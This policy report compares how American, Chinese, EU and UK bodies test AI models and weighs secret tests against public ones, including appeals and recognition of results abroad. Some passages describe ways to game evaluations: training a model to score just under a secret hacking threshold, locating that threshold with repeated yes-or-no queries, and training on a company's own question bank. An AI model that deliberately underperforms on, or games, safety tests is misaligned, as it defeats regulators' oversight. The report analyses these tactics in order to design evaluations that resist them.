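The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom each give a public body a role in testing AI models. The American government keeps its test and most of the rules for it secret. China publishes its rules, but each company writes the questions for its own test. The European Commission can demand access to a model, while the UK's institute has to ask for it. No public document shows that any of the four uses randomised audits.

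### The American order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, or roughly how well they can attack or defend computer systems. The agencies also set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

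The same section describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the public gets the model later. Section 3 does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing an AI model.

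PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes a White House statement from the day of the signing: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". By late August, however, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models and did not name the companies taking part, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The framework is voluntary, so it is not strictly a mandated evaluation. It also has no pass or fail result. A high score leads to a government review and a possible delay, so a developer trying to game the test would aim for a low score. If the developer knew that the threshold was 20 hacking tasks out of 100, it could train its model to solve only 19 under test conditions.

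A secret threshold makes this harder, but the framework may let a developer work it out. Suppose a developer has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 64, whose results closely track the government's, and it asks the NSA about versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range in which the threshold lies, so six well-chosen questions would locate it to within a point. The NSA could prevent this by limiting how often each developer may ask.

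### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmarks but not the framework, so observers expected to read the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

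The next day, officials went through the framework with selected companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies only to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

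That last request is sensible, because testing an early version reveals little about the product. Excluding open models is harder to defend on testing grounds. They are the easiest to test in secret, because an agency can run them on its own computers. The reported details do not show who controls the machines that run the closed models.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay confidential but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It also warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help them entrench their position. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026)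 notes that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

The burden on small developers is probably limited for now, because most of their models are unlikely to be covered. Under the order, they can also ask whether a model would be covered, but they cannot plan for the answer because they know neither the criteria nor what a review would involve.

### The request for the records

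Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with certain exemptions. It sued four government bodies on 1 September, as Allen recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

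The government's reply of 30 October listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

| Records | Pages | Main reasons given for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
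| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. At least one covered model must have existed by then.

The national security exemption covers only classified information. Applying it to the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless officials classified the framework later or classified only part of it. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that claim by early November.

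### Secret questions and secret rules

The government has a good case for hiding the test items. As Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, attackers could use detailed benchmarks to evaluate or improve their own systems. A leaked mathematics question only spoils the test, but a realistic task about breaking into a power station's controls could also teach an attacker something, and it would reveal which attacks the NSA considers possible.

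Events in late 2026 strengthen this case. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials asked them to pause the work, partly because they feared China would steal it. If the government had published a test of this ability in the summer, foreign intelligence agencies would have learnt that the approach was worth trying.

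Officials can also argue for hiding the list of trusted partners, since publishing it would show thieves which companies hold an unreleased model. But neither argument is a reason to hide how the government defines a covered model, who carries out the review or how a developer learns the result. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) likewise would let the government restrict details that could help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding definitions and evaluation criteria.

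Hiding the rules may also make the test less effective. In Lazear's economic model, a secret check deters people only because they know roughly how likely it is and how severe the penalty for failing would be. A developer that knows neither has no clear reason to change how it trains its models. The companies at the August meeting may know enough to respond, but other developers have to guess.

The US government already runs a test with secret data and public rules. NIST's programme for AI models, which began in July, runs volunteers' models on unseen data, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) explains how it works. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to the programme's home page, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Publishing a plan for such tasks reveals little sensitive information.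 The NSA would have to leave more out of a plan for hacking tests, but it could still publish who writes the tasks, how experts check them and how often the tasks are replaced.

The classified items also need an independent check. The NSA's director applies a standard that the NSA helped to write, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and staff with experience in cybersecurity. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. Even so, experts could find faults like those in FrontierMath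 by solving a sample of the tasks without the answer key, without revealing anything to attackers.

### A voluntary scheme with pressure behind it

Section 3's ban on licensing applies only to that section, and the government has other ways to stop a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Londoño refers to export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

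VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He says the NSA's scrutiny is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". His article does not name the models or explain how officials reached these decisions, so it is weak evidence about how the classified test works. If the report is right, though, companies face penalties without a published standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model was dangerous, badly tested or politically unwelcome.

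The voluntary arrangement can also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### China's company-written question banks

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers chatbots and other services that generate content for the public, and it supports the registration of services that could shape public opinion. It lists 31 safety risks, from promoting terrorism to infringing copyright. The test draws on three banks of questions, and the Standardization Administration of China sets these minimums:

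| Question bank | Size | Random sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The company that provides the service builds the question banks and must update them at least once a month. The standard doesn't specify how many questions must change, so replacing a handful seems to be enough. It suggests training models on safety test questions but doesn't require these to differ from the questions in the final test.

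A random sample offers little protection when the company wrote every question. A developer whose model refuses 80% of dangerous questions could reach an expected 95% by training it on 375 of the 500 questions, and could just as easily train it on all of them. Lazear's announced pools work only if covering the pool takes real effort and makes the model safer. Covering a bank of 500 familiar questions takes little effort and may leave the model just as dangerous on other questions.

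Total scores can also hide a serious weakness on a single risk. The standard requires only 50 general questions and 20 refusal questions on terrorism and extremism. If a model mishandled all of these and no others, it would score 97.5% on a minimum-sized general bank and 96% on the refusal bank. It would then pass the refusal test about 95% of the time. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, whoever wrote the questions.

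Monthly updates are still useful because they push companies to look for new ways in which users cause trouble, and a conscientious company will find faults that an old question bank missed. But rotation by the tested company does almost nothing to prevent teaching to the test, because the company has the new questions before anyone else and has a reason to write easy ones.

Officials may have better questions of their own. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, were testing companies' models with batches of questions in a compulsory review. The present standard, which came later, doesn't mention an official question set. Little is publicly known about how many questions officials use or how often they change them. If companies cannot see the questions, they are probably the only real hidden test in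 the Chinese system.

The regulator could also build a hidden test from the companies' refusal banks. Banks from 50 companies would give it 25,000 questions, with only 500 written by any one company. It could then test each company's model on the other companies' questions. This would work only if the companies did not share their banks, and many of them already work together on the rules. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all helped to draft the standard.

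It is also unclear how far authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures in such a competitive industry, according to a note accompanying its English translation.

### The European Union's power to evaluate

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. As in China, the company therefore runs the routine tests itself.

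Article 92 lets the European Commission run its own evaluation through the AI Office, its department for AI. It can do so on two grounds:

- The Commission has requested documents from the developer, but they are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act.
- The Commission wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

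The AI Office first consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It may also discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with the developer. The Commission can then request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and the Act leaves the detailed arrangements to a separate implementing act.

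These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, so they were only four months old in December. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could begin without the public knowing. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can request changes to the model or have it restricted or withdrawn from the market. These are the clearest published penalties in the four systems, and they may be enough to deter neglect by a large company.

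Article 92 gives the Commission the power to test but provides no question bank, pass mark or schedule for replacing questions. The Commission could write hidden questions or hire red-teamers, and choosing different methods each time would make it difficult to train for a particular test. However, a developer that receives a formal request knows that a test is coming and why. To keep its questions out of the developer's logs, the Commission could use its right to access by other technical means to ask for testing in a secure enclave.

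### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models before and after release. Its access depends on those companies' agreement, which limits what it can insist on. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, lists what it wants from companies, including a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular discussions with their technical staff.

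The institute publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, along with general descriptions of its methods and some of its results. Outsiders can learn how it builds a test without seeing all the questions. It asks developers to promise not to log its tests, and it does not want to reveal its full testing methodology to them. Staff see sensitive material only if they need it, and they use code names for companies and tests.

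This is close to Truong and colleagues' recommendation to keep test content private and make test design public, but it relies on developers' promises not to keep logs.

The institute plans each evaluation before it receives the model. Staff write down the tasks, scoring rules and intended analysis, and draft the report. They finalise the prompts later because they have to adapt them to the model. They use one set of tasks to work out how to get the best performance from the model and another to measure it, so that tuning their prompts does not inflate the result.

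The early account describes three levels of testing. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report. If they reveal something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on new attacks and limited work by experts. The most serious cases get full expert red-teaming, which can take several weeks. All three levels together could easily take longer than the 30 days available under the American framework. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on similar models available earlier, but it would have to show that the results apply to the released product.

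A bad result has no automatic legal consequence. Developers can use the findings to improve their safeguards, and the government learns about new risks. The institute wrote that the science was too immature for it to certify models as safe. Developers therefore have less reason to cheat than they would under a pass mark, which may partly explain why they cooperate. If Parliament made the same test a condition of sale, developers would have a much stronger incentive to break a promise not to keep logs.

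### The four systems compared

| | Who holds the items | Renewal | Randomness | What is public | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Government agencies, with the NSA's director deciding on coverage | Agencies must maintain the test, but any schedule is secret | None disclosed | The order, but not the framework, items or threshold | A request for early access, with reports of models blocked |
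| China | The tested company, and possibly officials | At least monthly, by the company | Random sample from the company's own bank | Bank sizes, methods and pass marks | Non-compliance, which may affect registration |
| European Union | The Commission or its experts, if they write any | No schedule in the Act | None required | The legal powers and penalties | Required changes, restriction or withdrawal |
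| United Kingdom | The institute | The institute revises its methods, without a published schedule | None described | Software, general methods and some results | Advice to the developer |

China's sampling of questions is the only random element in the table, and it falls short of a randomised audit because the company can prepare for every question that might come up. The EU's evaluations are closer to the targeted inspections in Gujarat, since the Commission acts on a warning or a gap in the evidence. Targeted inspections there found more serious polluters than random visits did, so targeting may be a good use of a small staff, although a developer that attracts no suspicion may never be checked.

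The EU, the UK and the US could add random checks without new powers to demand access. Their testers could send randomly drawn questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the official test. This method would not let them test a model before its release or switch off its safeguards. The UK institute is well placed to try it, because it already tests models after release to see how they perform in ordinary use.

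## Legal disputes and joint tests: contesting a secret result and recognising it abroad

A developer that fails a secret test will want to know why, and a foreign regulator will want to know how far to rely on a pass. American courts and legislatures have dealt with the first problem in disputes over job tests, admission exams, teacher ratings and bank supervision. Judges have protected exam questions, but one judge objected strongly when a school district used scores that nobody could check. Governments have much less experience recognising hidden AI tests from abroad. When safety institutes from several countries tested the same AI models together, small differences in method affected their results even though they shared the questions.

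### Exam questions in court

In 1971, ten workers at a Detroit Edison power plant applied for better jobs there, and the company rejected them all because of their scores on its aptitude tests. Their union filed a grievance and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and the scores. The company handed over its studies of the tests' validity, but would show the questions and answer sheets only to a psychologist chosen by the union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law, ordered the company to give both directly to the union, on condition that the union keep them from anyone who might take the tests.

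In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that this order went too far. The union was not a party to the case, so a court would have had trouble punishing it for a leak, and even a careful union might reveal questions by accident. The Court also let the company withhold individual scores unless the workers agreed to their release. The psychologist could still have checked the tests for the workers, so they did not have to take the result on trust. The ruling concerns a private employer's duties to a union, so it is only a rough guide to what a government must show a company whose product it bans.

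In the same year, New York's legislature instead passed a law requiring makers of college and graduate admission tests to file the scored questions, accepted answers and scoring rules with the state within 30 days of releasing scores. Students could get copies of the questions and their own answers. Questions that did not count towards the score could stay secret, so test makers could still use hidden anchor items to compare one exam with the next.

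Test makers could not reuse an exam once it was released, so they offered fewer test dates in New York. The Association of American Medical Colleges sued, arguing that the law violated its copyright. It won an early injunction and then a ruling in 1990, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling a year later because the copyright question depended on disputed facts. New York later reduced the number of exams that test makers had to release.

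Openness also led to corrections. After the College Board began returning questions on the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, a Florida student showed in 1981 that the official answer to a geometry problem was wrong. The problem asked how many faces a solid made by gluing two pyramids together would have. The official answer was seven, but some of the faces line up, so the correct answer is five. The College Board raised about 240,000 scores. As with FrontierMath, expert reviewers had missed a mistake that an outsider found once the question was public.

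Estimates of the cost of releasing test questions vary widely. *An Examination in Secrecy* (Boser, 2001) reports that Arizona's schools superintendent expected release to increase the state's $1 million annual testing cost eightfold. Massachusetts, which already released almost all its questions, put the cost at 10% to 15% of a $5 million programme, or at most $750,000 a year. It saved money by trying out new questions during each live exam, which kept replacements ready. An AI agency could do the same, but developers would receive the replacement questions early unless the agency ran the model in a secure enclave.

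People also learn the format from released questions. Texas released its exams, and some teachers told pupils to choose the answer with a division sign whenever a question contained "if" and "times". Boser quotes a testing expert who preferred to release only a few items and have universities review the rest.

### Scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district rated teachers with a formula that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test scores, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. SAS, which supplied the formula, treated the software as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because each score depended on the others and it would have to rerun the whole analysis.

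The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let its claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The judge reasoned that teachers could not challenge a dismissal properly if they could not find errors in the score behind it. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. The judge rejected the union's broader argument that the formula was too irrational to use at all. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

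A settlement after a preliminary ruling is weak precedent. The teachers also had existing jobs, which the American constitution protects against unfair removal, while a company applying to sell a new AI model may have no comparable right. An order to withdraw a model already on sale would be closer to the Houston case. The ruling also points to a risk in equating, since an agency that corrects one anchor item may have to recalculate the results of every model tested since.

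### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The closest parallel to a mandated AI evaluation is the annual stress test run by the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. The Fed writes a scenario for a severe recession, and its models estimate how much each large bank would lose. Since 2020, the results have affected how much capital the banks must hold. According to the Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a bank's stress capital buffer is the projected fall in its capital ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends. For example, if a bank's capital is 13% of its risk-weighted assets, the models project a low of 10%, and dividends add half a percentage point, its buffer is 3.5%. If the bank has $1 trillion of these assets, a change of one percentage point in the models' estimate raises or lowers its requirement by $10 billion.

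The Fed used to announce the scenarios by mid-February without asking for comments, and it described its models without publishing them in full. One reason for secrecy was that banks could game the test if they knew the equations. A bank could buy assets whose losses the models underestimated, which would lower its capital requirement without making it safer. The other reason was that too many banks might make the same investments, which is the danger in Leitner and Williams's theory.

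In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would make the tests more transparent. Bank trade groups sued at almost the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* explains that the groups faced a January deadline and wanted to keep their right to sue in case the reforms fell short. They argued that the models worked like binding rules, so the law required the Fed to publish them and consider objections first. Banking Dive quotes their complaint that the models were "adopted in secret" and produced "vacillating and unexplained requirements".

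The banks asked for a judgment in March 2025, according to the timeline in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*. Two months later, the court paused the case at both sides' request so that the Fed could write new rules. In October, the Fed published its models and proposed to invite yearly comments on its scenarios and on any material change to the models. It also proposed to test the banks' balance sheets as they stood at the end of September, shortly before it published the draft scenarios, so banks could comment on a scenario but not rearrange their investments to suit it.

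*The case against disclosure.* Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned in *Federal Reserve Joins Banking Industry in Pausing Stress Test Lawsuit* (2025) that published models would be easier to game and would create a false sense of security. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was more worried about delay. He dissented in February 2026 when the Fed kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he explained that he had predicted public comment would make the tests stagnate and thought this was already happening.

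Supporters of disclosure replied that supervisors could still catch gaming through their regular examinations of banks (Hintze, 2026). Publishing the models can also improve them, because banks know their own businesses. The Fed is asking for comments on how its models estimate non-interest income, and the banks have suggested changes for credit card rewards and wealth management. But banks have little reason to point out errors that work in their favour, so their comments may make the models both more accurate and more lenient.

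The Fed approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. They largely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, from a Chinese financial news site. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's last two results, and it expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half. Averaging alone would halve the typical swing if a bank's results varied independently from year to year. It also delays the response to real changes, because a bank that suddenly becomes riskier at first faces only half of the increase in its requirement.

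Barr cast the only vote against the rules and said they would significantly weaken the tests. He had earlier suggested separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). The tests could then stay unpredictable, because a bad result would no longer raise a bank's requirement automatically. Similarly, a bad result in the UK AI Security Institute's tests already leads to advice instead of a ban.

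中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026) reported in December that the banks had decided to withdraw their lawsuit, so no court ruled on whether the secret models were legal. The threat of a ruling still seems to have influenced the Fed. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as regretting that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

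It is too early to say who was right about gaming. All 32 banks passed in 2026, but Barr says that the Fed had also changed its models in ways that made the test easier. Disclosure is more dangerous for an AI agency than for the Fed, because a developer can train a model on published questions in days, while a bank has to restructure its investments to exploit a published equation. An agency could reasonably invite comments on its test design every year, but inviting comments on each new question would spoil the question.

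### Remedies for a developer that fails

An AI agency can help a developer contest a result without publishing the current test. Suppose a chatbot refuses 282 of the 300 dangerous questions in the chemistry test, three short of the pass mark. The developer suspects that the scoring program mistook some careful refusals for harmful answers.

One remedy is to release questions after the agency retires them, as in New York. If the agency replaces a third of the test every year, then within a year the developer will see some of the questions its model failed, and within three years it will see the rest. This exposes bad questions, but it is slow for a company whose product is off the market, and it shows every developer the test's format.

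A retest on a fresh version of the test is faster. The agency should test exactly the same model again, because a retrained model is a new submission, not an appeal. It must also decide how to combine the two results. The table shows the chance that a model eventually passes if its developer appeals after a failed first test.

| Rule for appeals | Model that refuses 96% of the question bank | Model that refuses 94% |
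|---|---|---|
| No retest | 85% | 28% |
| Pass if the retest succeeds | 98% | 48% |
| Pass if the two tests together reach 95% | 94% | 33% |

Adding the two tests together is the better rule because it corrects more than half of the wrongful failures and lets through only a few more unsafe models. However, the agency gives up 300 fresh questions for each appeal, and a retest cannot correct a fault in the scoring program because the fault would affect both versions.

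To find such faults, the agency could let an independent expert with security clearance read the questions, the model's replies and the scores. The developer could choose the expert from an approved list, much as the union in Detroit could have chosen a psychologist. The expert would sign a confidentiality agreement with real penalties, which would address the Supreme Court's objection that nobody could punish the union for a leak. The developer would still have to accept the expert's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, and each expert is another person who could leak the questions.

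The expert should review the 18 answers that counted against the model and also check the answers marked as refusals, or at least a random sample of them large enough to estimate how many are marked wrongly. Suppose the scoring program wrongly marked three refusals as harmful and three harmful answers as refusals. Checking only the 18 failures would raise the score to 285 and the model would pass, although its correct score is 282.

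A developer might also suspect that the agency changed the questions after seeing the developer's results. The agency can rule this out by publishing, before the test, a hash of a file that contains the questions, the scoring rules and the pass mark. A hash is the same kind of short code that Cruz and Aji would use for their sealed exam. The file also needs a long random number, or somebody could guess a short question and check the guess against the hash.

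A single hash of the test is awkward if the agency wants to reveal only a few questions, because checking it requires the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids this. The agency hashes each question with a separate random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To prove later that one of 600 questions was in the original test, it reveals that question, its random number and at most ten other hashes. The expert or the developer can then check the disputed questions while the others stay secret.

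A hash reveals almost nothing about the questions. It shows that nobody altered them, but not that they were fair or that the replies were scored correctly. The agency must also commit to one file for each test, since it could otherwise publish several hashes and later choose the file that gave the result it wanted.

None of these remedies helps a developer that doesn't know which rule it broke. In the American framework, the government keeps its definitions and criteria secret, so a company may have no basis for an appeal even if an expert confirms every score.

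### Why a pass is hard to recognise abroad

A regulator in another country, like the developer, cannot see the hidden test questions, and it also lacks the developer's knowledge of the model. It may know that a chatbot refused 96% of the questions, but not whether they were easy, whether they were in a language its own citizens speak, or whether the company now sells a different version. It may also suspect the home government of favouring a national company.

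Repeating the test would settle some of these doubts, but the foreign regulator doesn't have the questions. Reproducibility may also be a legal requirement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test. A foreign hidden test could meet that standard only if somebody the EU trusts can repeat it.

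Governments have handled a similar problem in computer security. Under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, member states accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls and periodically check how other members certify products. Since 2014, they have recognised certificates automatically only at fairly basic levels of testing, or where members have written the requirements together. Recognition of more demanding certificates usually depends on separate agreements between countries that trust each other. Recognition of AI tests may also start with simple tests and small groups of countries.

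### The network's joint tests

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name a year later, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes. Its members have run three joint tests, mainly to compare their methods.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and how often it invented facts when answering questions about a given text. They found that small differences in how institutes ran a test could affect the results.

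Singapore led the second exercise, on safety in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, then gave them to two models with public weights. People and a language model scored the replies. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic scoring varied between languages. The participants recommended adapting prompts to each culture and giving human scorers clearer instructions.

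Disagreements over scoring could easily reverse a legal decision. Suppose two countries put the same 300 dangerous questions to a chatbot. One counts 288 replies as refusals and passes the chatbot. The other counts nine of those replies as harmful because the chatbot refused at first but then gave some useful details, so it records 279 refusals and fails the chatbot.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The tasks came from public benchmarks, and the participants cared more about problems with the methods than about the models' scores.

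These exercises help show how comparable tests are, but they did not test recognition. No government had to accept another country's pass without seeing the questions, and no product's sale depended on the result. The disagreements arose among institutes that wanted to cooperate, so governments with competing interests could disagree more.

### The best-practice document

The network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. Its most useful advice for recognition is about making results comparable. Evaluators should always score replies with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but they may change prompts and settings if the aim is to get each model's best performance. They should tune those prompts on separate questions, typically 70% to 80% of the items, and use the rest only for the final result.

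Evaluators should also keep full logs of the test and of the automatic judge, and record the model version, the settings and the company that ran the model. The same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company runs it, for example because one stores its weights less precisely, so two honest regulators could get different results from what looks like the same product. A foreign expert can use complete logs to find the cause, but the logs also contain every question, so they need as much protection as the test itself.

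The network leaves several important subjects out of the document, including how to write new tests, how to interpret results, and red-teaming. It also explicitly excludes automated refusal tests. A country that wanted to recognise a foreign version of the chemistry test would therefore find advice on logs and scoring but no agreed standard for the test itself. Members plan more guidance, particularly on agents.

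The network has no agreed rule on what evaluators should publish. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for openness but would withhold details such as datasets on chemical or nuclear hazards and successful jailbreaks. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls this "selective disclosure". The approach resembles Truong and colleagues' split between test content and test design. It would let a foreign regulator judge the method, but not check whether the hidden questions match their description.

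### Ways to recognise a hidden test

Several countries could write one question bank and share custody of it. Each could inspect the questions and repeat the test, and a developer would need to pass only once. They would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, which may be possible for chemical weapons but not for political speech. China's list of 31 risks includes political content that many other countries protect.

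*National sets.* Each country could keep its own questions and share only enough to compare scores. Anchor models with public weights suit this better than anchor items, which can leak. Suppose one such model refuses 94% of country A's questions and 92% of country B's, while a better one refuses 97% and 96%. By interpolation, a score of 95% on B's test corresponds to about 96.3% on A's. If both countries require 95%, B could accept A's result only when the model scored at least 96.3% on A's test.

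This conversion works for models similar to the anchors. A chatbot could refuse nearly all of A's English questions and still answer dangerous questions in B's language, so B should at least run a short test of its own.

B could send inspectors to watch A test the model, in what is called a witnessed run. They would check the hash of the questions, the model's version number and the scoring, and leave without copies. They could also examine a random sample of questions. If a tenth of the questions were faulty, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one faulty question. This suits a few important models, but the inspectors need technical skill, and A has to trust them not to memorise what they read.

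B could instead put its own hidden questions to the model in a secure enclave, as Singapore's institute did with a Google model in August 2026. B would not have to rely on A's questions or scoring. But each country would still be running its own test, though more cheaply, rather than recognising another country's. A company selling in ten countries might still face ten tests, although it could use the same encrypted system for all of them.

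For countries that already cooperate, national test sets with anchor models and occasional witnessed runs seem the most practical combination. The countries do not need a common question bank, and one country's bad questions or leaks do not compromise the others' tests.

### Leaks and distrust between states

Shared custody becomes riskier with each copy. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance of leaking the questions each year. The chance of at least one leak within five years is then about 10% with one holder and 64% with ten. The 2% is only an illustration, but the number of copies matters at any plausible rate.

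School exams show how hard it is to keep a test secret when there are many copies. *Opponents of High-Stakes Tests Seek To Breach Exam Security* (Boser, 2000) describes three cases within six months in which people sent secret exams to newspapers. Chicago's school district sued the editor of a teachers' paper for $1.3 million for printing an entire pilot exam in 1999. The paper printed three more questions while the case was pending, and a federal appeals court ruled for the district in 2003. Maryland and New York reduced the risk by delivering exams only on the day of the test.

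AI agencies can also encrypt the question bank and divide the key so that any six of ten members can open it together, but no smaller group can. A thief who broke into one member would then get nothing useful. This protects the questions only in storage, because a computer has to decrypt them during the test. The agencies could also put a few unique questions in each member's copy. If a new model did suspiciously well on the questions that only one member held, the others would know where to look for the leak.

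A government might also fear that a rival state would use shared questions on hacking or weapons to plan attacks, or to train its own companies' models to pass the tests. It might suspect that the rival's hidden test was a trade barrier. National interests play a part even among the network's members. NIST (2026) writes that the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

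An enclave does not remove this distrust, because each side has to trust the manufacturer of the chip. Chinese and American agencies might not rely on certificates from each other's companies. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium by showing only a green or red light, without revealing the weapon's design. The owner feared that the equipment would record secrets, while the inspectors feared that someone had rigged the light. The three parties built prototypes but never put the system into use.

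Rival states can recognise failures more easily than passes. If one country's testers get a chatbot to write a working recipe for a toxic gas, another country can send the chatbot the same request and have its own chemists check the answer. The second country doesn't need to trust the first country's test, although the first has to reveal one successful attack. A pass can't be checked this way, because it depends on all the questions and on how hard the testers tried.
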